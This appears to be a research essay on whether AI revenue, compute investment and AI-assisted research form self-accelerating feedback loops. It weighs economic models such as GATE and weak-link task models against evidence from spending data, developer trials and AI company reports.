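Growth would probably slow well before revenue reached any ceiling, because the most willing customers would already have bought. In a standard S-curve, growth is proportional to the room that remains. A company that tripled its revenue every year when it was far below the ceiling would grow only 1.7-fold a year at half the ceiling. The loop gain falls in the same way, so a loop with a gain of 1.2 when revenue is tiny drops below one once revenue passes a sixth of the ceiling. For the middle ceiling, a sixth is $150 billion, slightly more than the two companies'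 present run rate.

This calculation holds the ceiling still. For the loop to keep accelerating, better models have to raise it about as fast as revenue grows.

### Prices far below wages

A seller without rivals could charge close to the full wage. If several companies sell similar models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them. Suppose $3 of compute can do work that an accountant would be paid $60 to do. The price could then fall to little more than 5% of the wage, which would reduce the $0.9 trillion in the illustration to about $0.18 trillion. The companies would spend nearly all of that on running their models and have hardly any left to train the next one.

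The RAND report *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) considers two extremes. If monopolists own the AI systems, most of the replaced wages become business profits. If capable AI is widely available at about the cost of running it, AI-provided goods and services undercut many existing firms and earn little or no margin.

Graylin, who has worked in the AI and chip industries for decades, expects something close to the second outcome. Graylin argues that if AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, the price of a $4 loaf will fall towards $0.40 and the savings will go to consumers. Graylin and colleagues also studied 51 company AI projects. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI agents worked by themselves and referred only some cases to people, and 30% where people had to approve the work. Graylin says this gain went, for the time being, to the companies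 that used the AI rather than to its developers.

Researchers have measured a capture share of roughly a tenth among consumers, which also suggests a low price. At 10% of the wage, AI revenue in the illustration would be $0.36 trillion.

Wages may soon stop being the right starting point for estimating AI revenue. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models a competitive economy in which AI can do all work, and finds that the value of automated work depends on the compute needed to reproduce it. If better algorithms halve that compute, the work loses half its value, whatever people used to earn for it. The same could happen to individual kinds of work before AI can do everything. Once several cheap models can do bookkeeping, bookkeepers' old wages are a poor guide to what anyone will pay for it.

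Token prices are already falling quickly. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) uses data from Ramp, which handles card spending and bill payments for US businesses, to show that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month. After that fall, customers have to use 27% more tokens to keep revenue level. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October.

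### The tasks people still do

Automated work can also lose value because people have to do the rest of the job. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a set of essential tasks, or "weak links". The scarcest tasks limit total output, so even an infinite amount of one task leaves it finite. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set this elasticity well below one.

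The effect on AI revenue can be severe. Take an elasticity of 0.5 and tasks of equal importance. If Yᵢ is the amount of each task and Y is total output, then

1/Y = average of 1/Yᵢ

Suppose AI takes over 30% of the tasks and people go on doing the other 70% as before. In a competitive market, with output starting at 100, the results are:

| Amount of the automated tasks done | Total output | Value of the automated tasks |
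|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 30 |
| 2× | 118 | 21 |
| 10× | 137 | 5.6 |
| 100× | 142 | 0.6 |

A hundred times as many draft contracts are worth very little if the same few lawyers still have to negotiate them. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, the automated tasks would be worth 11 in the tenfold case, still far below 30. Under these assumptions, running more copies of a model reduces the industry's revenue.

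Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones on the precedent of computers. People now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses matrix inversion, a standard calculation on a table of numbers, as an example of what limits productivity. A computer can invert a matrix extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

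Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide work into intelligence work and physical work. In their model, the returns to intelligence level off however fast AI improves, as long as the two kinds of work complement each other. In a school, for example, AI can improve the teaching materials, but pupils still need a classroom and a teacher, so further improvements eventually make little difference. If people can easily replace physical goods and in-person services with virtual ones, the returns need not level off.

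That condition is the weakest part of the argument. Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity from research on how factories substitute machines for workers, which may be a poor guide to how well an online lesson can replace a classroom. Intelligence work is also a large part of the economy. They note that 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the use of AI might grow a lot before physical work became the main obstacle.

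Critics of Jones and Tonetti also dispute how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to this question. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to arrive earlier than it does in even Jones's fastest scenario.

Weak links also make the next task to automate more valuable. In the tenfold case in the table, the tasks that people still do are worth 88% more than before. A developer whose model drafts contracts and then learns to negotiate them would therefore enter a more valuable market than its first. The weak-link argument is a much stronger objection to the quantity channel than to the quality channel, as long as better models keep mastering new tasks.

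Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support this reading. If US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving their machines, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated, a method they call "heroic".

### Revenue that replaces no wages

The ceiling could also be too low, because AI can do work that nobody was paid to do. Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts and pays lawyers $600 per contract to check the 100 most important ones, for a total of $60,000. If a model can check a contract for $20, the company might have it check all 10,000 for $200,000, more than three times the wages that the model could replace.

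Companies' plans suggest that a lot of AI spending is of this kind, or helps existing employees do more. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives in March 2026. On average, firms planned to spend $2,068 per employee on AI that year, up from $1,358 in 2025. They expected AI to reduce their need for workers by about 1% over the next 12 months. If a worker costs $90,000 a year, cutting 1% of jobs saves $900 per employee, less than half of the planned spending. The rest has to pay for itself through other gains, such as higher output or savings in later years.

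Firms that spend on AI may even hire more. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) combines Ramp's spending data with workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms and finds that firms that adopt AI increase employment by 10%. But firms that expect to grow may also be more willing to buy AI, and adopters can take business from competitors, who then employ fewer people. The result is therefore better evidence about individual firms than about the total wage bill.

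Consumers and advertisers also provide revenue unrelated to wages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most consumer AI tools are still free or nearly free, so developers could collect some of the consumer surplus through subscriptions or advertisements. But even the whole US surplus of $172 billion a year would be less than a fifth of the middle ceiling.

### The $28.5 trillion market

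SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave a far higher figure when it filed to sell shares in 2026. It put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, of which AI accounts for $26.5 trillion, Fortune (2026) reports:

| Part of the AI market | SpaceX's estimate |
|---|---|
| Business applications | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Consumer subscriptions | $0.76 trillion |
| Digital advertising | $0.6 trillion |

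Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) explains that a total addressable market is the maximum revenue available, so SpaceX is not forecasting that it will earn this much. The AI figure is more than a fifth of world output, even though it leaves out China and Russia. It probably counts some money twice, because AI companies pay for infrastructure with revenue from applications and subscriptions.

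Graylin notes that the world spends only $5–6 trillion a year on information technology and software, and infers that the rest of the $22.7 trillion must come from replacing white-collar workers. The rest is about $17 trillion, or 57% of Graylin's figure for white-collar pay worldwide. To earn that much, AI would have to be able to do, say, 80% of white-collar tasks, firms would have to give it 80% of those, and the price would have to be about 90% of the wage. The first two conditions are conceivable after broad automation. The third seems much less likely, unless one company had no serious rivals.

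SpaceX estimates subscriptions and advertising at about $1.4 trillion. That is only 5% of its estimate of the AI market, but more than the middle ceiling of $0.9 trillion. If AI could earn a third of that $1.4 trillion, the ceiling would rise by about half.

### What companies pay now

Most companies spend almost nothing on AI compared with what they pay their employees. Barrero and colleagues estimate that US firms will spend about $280 billion in 2026. That is less than 2% of US pay, and it includes hardware, training and technical staff as well as payments to AI developers. More than half of the firms expect to spend $200 or less per employee that year. Kharazian finds a similar figure in Ramp's data, where the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, or $196 at an annual rate.

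A few firms spend vastly more:

| Firms in Ramp's data | Monthly AI spending per employee, in Ramp's June report | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $11.38 | $16.32 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 |
| Top 1% | $7,450 | $10,200 |

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found in June that even the top 1% of firms spent less than half an engineer's salary per employee on AI. By October the share had risen to 64%, based on The Next Web's estimate of about $16,000 a month for that salary. At October's growth rate of 9% a month, these firms' AI spending per employee would match an engineer's pay in about five months.

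AI revenue could go higher still. If one engineer directs agents that do the work of three, the employer may sensibly spend more on the agents than on the engineer, because the relevant comparison is with the wages of the people the firm would otherwise have hired. The Next Web reports that an Nvidia executive already spends more on compute than on their employees' salaries.

So far, though, most business use of AI seems to depend on people being at work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that Sunday's share of weekly token use by Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Agents that worked around the clock would push that share towards a seventh, or 14%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. Use of some autonomous agents could also fall on Sundays, since customer-service agents, for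 example, have more to do when customers are active. But if Stevens is right, firms mostly buy AI to help their employees, and the need for supervision still limits how much they buy.

By Kharazian's count, the top 1% of firms provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. These firms are mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. If their spending levelled off near the cost of an engineer, it could rise by only about half. The two AI companies' business revenue could then triple only if all other firms spent nine times as much as they do now.

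Between June and October, customer service and support rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, while engineering accounted for 72%. But Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheaper models, and spending outside the leading firms is growing slowly. The median firm spent 6% more in October than in September, while the top 10% spent about the same. At 6% a month, a ninefold increase takes more than three years.

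## Whole-economy models: reinvesting output compared with reinvesting revenue

If AI made the whole economy grow faster, customers' budgets would limit AI revenue less, because wages and spending rise with output. In the economy-wide loop, part of the extra output from automation is reinvested in more automation. Ordinary machines already create a loop like this, but it is weak because they need workers to run them.

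### Machines with and without workers

Take an economy that produces $100 a year with $300 worth of machines and a fixed number of workers. It invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. Suppose 1% more machines raise output by only a third of 1%, because the same workers have to run them all. Output grows by about 1.1% in the first year and more slowly after that. Growth stops when output reaches about $129 a year, because all investment then goes to replacing worn-out machines.

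Now suppose machines can also do the workers' jobs. Reinvested output then adds workers as well as tools, so twice as many machines produce twice as much. The same economy grows by 3.3% a year for as long as it keeps investing:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If machine workers become so cheap that each dollar of machines yields $1 of output a year instead of 33 cents, growth rises to 20%.

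That is fast exponential growth at a constant rate. Growth accelerates while automation spreads and the economy moves from the slow rate to the fast one. It can keep accelerating afterwards if machine workers also do research, so that doubling their number more than doubles output. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives human history as a precedent. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people grew more food and thought of better ways to grow it.

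In their review of such models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

### GATE

In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), a simulation of the economy-wide loop. In *GATE* (2025), investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and algorithms. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" that do them. People, digital workers and ordinary machines together produce the world's output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

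In GATE, which has no AI companies, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time.

Under the model's default settings, AI can do every task once effective training compute reaches about 10^36.5 operations. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. Above 20% automation, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do roughly another 13% of all tasks. In this range, the share of human work AI can do rises log-linearly with compute, as test scores do.

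Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of tasks. They then added three obstacles to the model: companies receive little of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers cannot switch to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three obstacles, output still grew by 12% a year at 40% automation.

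The economy-wide loop could therefore become strong well before full automation, but only once AI does a large part of all human work, including physical work. In GATE, software can replace people in every task without robots, an assumption Epoch AI acknowledges is unrealistic.

### Would $25 trillion have been the right investment?

In GATE's default simulation, the best investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is roughly the share the world normally invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. Actual investment in AI compute was about 0.2% of output when GATE came out and still below 1% by late 2026.

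The figure is so high because full automation would bring enormous gains and the planner knows from the start that it is possible. Potlogea and Ho put total wages worldwide at around $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even a year earlier could justify spending trillions.

Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why actual investment is so far below this figure. Reducing the benefit that companies get from research hardly changed the model's initial investment. Adding uncertainty about how much AI can automate lowered it to about 15% of output, still far above the actual level. Investors may also fear regulation or high taxes, or expect robots to be expensive, and the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho do not know which reason matters most. They treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI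 could do.

GATE is weak evidence about what private investors should do, because its planner counts all benefits to everyone rather than only an investor's profit. The model also has no prices, wages or interest rates, so it cannot show whether anyone would get the $25 trillion back.

The model's cost assumptions also inflate the bill. Expanding the world's compute quickly is very expensive in GATE. With its default settings, the formula gives:

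| New compute per year, compared with the existing stock | Cost per chip, compared with a small order |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3× |
| 30% | 2.3× |
| 100% | 10× |
| 200% | 39× |

If the planner raised spending from Epoch AI's starting point of $200 billion to $25 trillion, and spent it all on chips, it would get only about four times as many new chips, because most of the money would go to the added cost of expanding quickly. The world roughly tripled its AI compute in 2025 without costs rising nearly that much, so the model's default settings probably overstate how much rapid expansion raises costs at present.

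### Explosive growth at 13% automation

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ask how much work AI has to do before growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps speeding up and would become infinite if nothing stopped it. In their model, this depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder, and the share of tasks that AI does in each part of the economy.

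If AI automates every sector equally, including research, the threshold is only 13% of tasks. Automating 8% doubles the long-run growth rate. Similarly, the multiplier 1/(1 − η) from the one-company models rises steeply as the gain approaches one. Automating a task in computer hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing ordinary goods. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

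The 13% depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson and colleagues set it at one, while GATE's default is about 0.6 and the weak-links example in the previous section used 0.5. Suppose again that AI takes over 30% of tasks and does ten times as much of them, while people do the rest as before. Leaving ordinary machines aside, and starting from an output of 100 with automated tasks worth 30:

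| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Value of the automated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weak-links example) | 137 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 (GATE) | 150 | 13 |
| 1 (Davidson and colleagues) | 200 | 60 |

Output rises in every case, but the value of the automated tasks rises only in the last. With GATE's elasticity, the economy could grow rapidly while revenue from existing AI work fell by more than half.

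Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that just above the threshold, the explosion could take many decades. An economy could therefore pass 13% automation without anyone noticing a change in its growth rate.

### What simulations can say about partial automation

Simulations are good for testing arguments about whether a few hard tasks must hold back growth. In GATE, growth can rise well above its present rate before AI can do those tasks, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

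GATE is much less useful for predicting when AI will automate 13% or 30% of work. It assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task, and Epoch AI estimates that this would take between 10^33 and 10^41 operations. Epoch AI also has only weak evidence for how much compute AI needs before it starts to take over more tasks. The model's results depend on these guesses, and Epoch AI advises against treating them as forecasts.

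GATE fits reality worst in the early years. Epoch AI chose the initial share of automated tasks so that the model would match actual spending on compute, but the planner immediately moves about a fifth of world output into AI. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. As long as people still do most tasks, AI investment depends on companies' earnings and investors' expectations of those earnings, and GATE leaves both out.

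Some of GATE's assumptions may also make its growth estimates too low. For example, it holds technology outside AI constant, so digital workers never discover a better battery or a new drug.

### One company compared with the world

A company that orders a few thousand extra chips pays about the market price. But increasing the world's supply of chips takes engineers, electricity and factories that could have made something else. AI has so far been small enough to draw these from the rest of the economy, but its costs are likely to rise as it needs a larger share of them.

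A company can also invest more than it earns, as Anthropic did in 2025 with investors' money. The world as a whole has no outside investors, so until output rises, each extra dollar that AI companies raise or borrow to spend on chips leaves a dollar less for consumption or other investment.

Taking sales from a rival makes a company grow but adds nothing to world output. Something similar can happen when AI replaces workers. Suppose a firm pays an AI developer $20 for work that an employee used to do for $60. If the employee finds another job that produces $60, total output rises by almost $60. If not, output hardly changes, and the firm has gained $40 while the employee has lost $60. The developer earns the same $20 either way, so the revenue–compute loop can be strong even when the economy-wide loop is weak.

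However, the economy-wide loop has an advantage because customers can also reinvest the value that developers don't capture. Suppose AI creates $1 trillion of value and developers receive a tenth of it, or $100 billion. At Anthropic's recent reinvestment ratio, they would spend $58 billion on compute. Customers keep the other $900 billion. If they put a little under 1% of it into AI chips and data centres, the same share as the world does now, that adds about $7 billion.

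At present, most of the money that returns to compute does so through AI revenue. GATE's planner could invest any part of the whole $1 trillion, which is one reason the loop is much stronger in the model than in reality.

### Does doubling compute nearly double revenue?

In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Benjamin Todd argues that the loop from chips to revenue and back is strong. Doubling compute lets AI companies run twice as many copies of their models and use twice as much compute for training. Twice as many copies should earn almost twice the revenue, and the extra training makes each copy more useful, so revenue can more than double. The companies then spend that revenue on chips, which have improved in the meantime.

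Several of these premises hold already. If a company keeps the same split between training and running models, doubling its total compute doubles the compute for both. Better models earn more, and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. But Todd also claims that doubling investment in chips has yielded roughly five times the computing power. That figure comes from the long-run history of chip research, whereas a company that doubles its order today gets twice as many chips of the same generation.

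The weak premise is that doubling the number of AI copies almost doubles revenue. Selling twice the quantity raises a company's revenue by 90% only if the elasticity of demand is about 13. Anthropic's serving costs suggest an elasticity of about 1.2, at which doubling the quantity sold raises revenue by only 11%.

Todd's premise would hold for AI workers who could replace people in any job. If there is one such worker for every 100 people, employers will pay about a human wage for it. A second one increases the workforce by only 1%, so wages barely fall. If 1% more labour lowers wages by a third of 1%, doubling the number of AI workers has these effects:

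| AI workers per 100 people | Extra revenue from doubling them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 61% |

Todd imagines a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour by doing a knowledge worker's job. AI companies would earn this much only while chips were scarce. If several developers had chips to spare, competition would push the price of that work close to $2 an hour. But if chips were scarce, chipmakers and cloud companies could demand much of the profit.

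Todd also notes that leading AI companies' compute has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Taking the middle of each range, the elasticity of revenue to compute is 1.2. This makes the loop look as if it is already accelerating, but it leaves out the improvement in algorithms over the same period. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew about 10.5-fold a year, and the elasticity of revenue to effective compute was 0.64. It is lower still if diffusion caused some of the revenue growth.

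According to a note in 80,000 Hours' version of the essay, competition and diminishing returns work against the loop but have not been strong enough to cancel it so far. The note also says there could be an intermediate phase in which AI lacks other inputs, such as the ability to handle physical objects. The argument is much stronger for the time after that phase than for the years before it.

### When AI becomes a noticeable part of the economy

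An AI company can behave as if the supply of money, chips and customers were unlimited only while AI is a small part of the economy. At present growth rates, AI won't stay small for long. Suppose the world invests $1 trillion a year in AI and triples the amount every year, while world output starts at $124 trillion and grows by 3% a year. AI investment would reach $27 trillion after three years, a fifth of output, and $81 trillion after four, more than half. After five years, it would exceed total output.

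| Yearly growth of AI investment | Yearly growth of world output | Years until AI takes 10% of output | Years until 25% | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 3× | 20% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 1.7× | 3% | 5.0 | 6.9 | 9.6 |

Even raising economic growth from 3% to 20% would postpone the 10% mark by only about five months. Tripling therefore has to end within a few years, whether or not AI transforms the economy. The 1.7-fold growth in the last row is about how fast spending by the largest cloud companies has recently grown, and it could continue into the 2030s.

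Too little revenue would probably end the tripling before a shortage of world output did. When AI investment reaches 10% of world output, it will be about $13 trillion a year. At Anthropic's recent reinvestment ratio, investing that much would require about $23 trillion of AI revenue, more than a third of all the wages in the world. Developers could hardly earn that much unless AI was doing a large share of the world's work, and by then the economy-wide loop should be raising output noticeably. If AI cannot do that much work, investors will stop increasing their spending at some point between today's 1% of world output and 10%.

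The shift from reinvesting revenue to reinvesting output would probably be gradual. As AI's share rises, developers run out of rivals to overtake, lenders run out of savings to redirect, and chips get harder to supply. Growth in AI spending then increasingly depends on growth in output. People would still be building the chip factories at first, so the high odds Forethought gives a robot-run loop would not yet apply.

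Todd thinks AI progress will quite likely slow gradually after 2028, as compute becomes harder to scale up, then speed up again in the 2030s once AI overcomes its last major weaknesses.

Even if the transition succeeds, AI companies could see growth in new compute slow down. Suppose AI investment settles at a quarter of world output, and output grows by 20% a year, faster than any large country's economy ever has. AI investment would then also grow by 20% a year, compared with about 70% for the largest cloud companies' spending now. With chips improving by 30% a year, the amount of new compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

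## Studies of AI research: the research loop compared with the revenue–compute loop

If growth in compute slows, AI progress will depend more on better algorithms. AI may be able to speed up the search for them through the research loop. Trials, surveys and company records give some idea of how much AI already speeds up this research.

### How much each ECI point has to add

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the gain of the research loop like this:

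gain = return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. The 6.5 is the slope of ECI scores against compute. The researchers assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as more compute does.

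The research loop can therefore sustain acceleration by itself if each ECI point adds at least 15% (1/6.5) to research effort. This is the same threshold as the 17% for revenue, because a continuous rate of 15% per point compounds to 17% over a full point.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first version of Claude Code in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point.

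| Rise in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Rise per point | Gain of the research loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2× | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12× | 17% | 1.0 |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's work, and research also needs compute. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If people contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and the gain is 0.19.

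But the loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The gain also appears to depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the gain rises to 1.2 with a slope of 6.5. But at that rate, a slope of 3.6 fits the growth in ECI scores better and would reduce the gain to about 0.65.

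### Developer trials

METR (2026) has run two trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

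These results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours otherwise.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if it leaves out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, but a trial without the tenth task would show no saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tasks without AI.

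### What workers report

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but by median estimates their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one. The rise in value is a better guide to the research loop, since unnecessary work does not improve algorithms.

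Respondents also estimated the effect in other years, with median answers of 1.3 times the value in March 2025, 2 times in March 2026 and 2.5 times in March 2027. If ECI scores rise by 14 points a year, these answers imply a research gain of about 0.2 in the first year and 0.1 in the second. Respondents therefore expect each ECI point to help them less than before, but few of them work at leading AI companies, and the 2027 figure is a guess about future models.

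Even the lower answers may be too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

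Anthropic's fourfold estimate has similar problems, since it comes from a poll of 130 people on the company's internal chat. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

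### Reports from the AI companies

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from close to zero at the start of the year. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Claude also worked with employees on about 90% of their work and that more than 30,000 agents were running at once.

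The 26% is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. It also doesn't measure speed. If people no longer had to spend any time on that 26%, they could finish all the work 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), provided they had enough compute. Claude's help with other work could increase this speedup, while time spent checking Claude's work would reduce it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in its research organisation now do 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but they had much more compute as well. Agents still do very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

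Public code shows a similar trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI warns that these figures overstate the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building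 its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

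The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

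METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of this share. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. New techniques can also raise the pace without help from AI. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four capability measures, which seems to have come from the invention of reasoning models.

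In the growth models, a gain of 0.5 in the research loop eventually doubles the pace, so a doubled pace does not imply a gain above one. If AI caused 80% of a twofold acceleration, it raised the pace 1.8-fold, which a gain of 0.44 would eventually produce. The same calculation with the 1.4-fold estimate gives a gain of about 0.24. The true gain could be higher in either case, because the loop has probably not had time to produce its full effect.

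### Why research needs compute as well as ideas

Researchers need a training run to test most ideas for improving a model. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for Chinese companies.

If AI lets researchers produce ten times as much work with the same compute, how much faster research goes depends on how easily that work can replace experiments. Suppose people and their AI assistants provide a third of research effort and experiments provide two thirds:

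| Elasticity of substitution between research work and experiments | Research effort with ten times the work | Highest possible effort without more experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2× | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.5× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even a million excellent AI researchers could make research at most 1.5 times as productive on the same chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from AI companies' spending, but their results were inconclusive.

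AI researchers need compute too. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. That same month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Researchers soon used about 85% of the freed chips for other models, so they evidently wanted to run more experiments than their chips had allowed.

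Some discoveries may even require large amounts of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study that compares algorithms by how much more compute a developer would need to get the same result without them. Josephson's team tested several on a small language model. Without the three that already help at small scale, a developer would need 3.5 times as much compute. Matching the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, would take 10 to 50 times as much compute at large scale, but much less in small models.

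Josephson estimates that such compute-dependent algorithms account for perhaps 99% of past gains. A company with few chips might therefore overlook the most valuable ideas, because they look useless in small tests. But nearly all the compute-dependent advances in the study are the transformer and designs derived from it, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how often such discoveries happen. The team also left out reinforcement learning and reasoning, which have driven much of the recent progress.

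Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outside researchers can get. On either view, a company that earns more can run more and larger experiments, so the revenue–compute loop also speeds up research.

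### Adding the two loops

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet calibrated the research loop and the revenue–compute loop together. The joint calibration in the following table uses simple arithmetic and is not a published estimate. The route connecting the two loops covers revenue spent on research.

| Case | Research loop | Revenue–compute loop | Sum of the two | Connecting route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
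| Research four times as productive; capability caused all revenue growth | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
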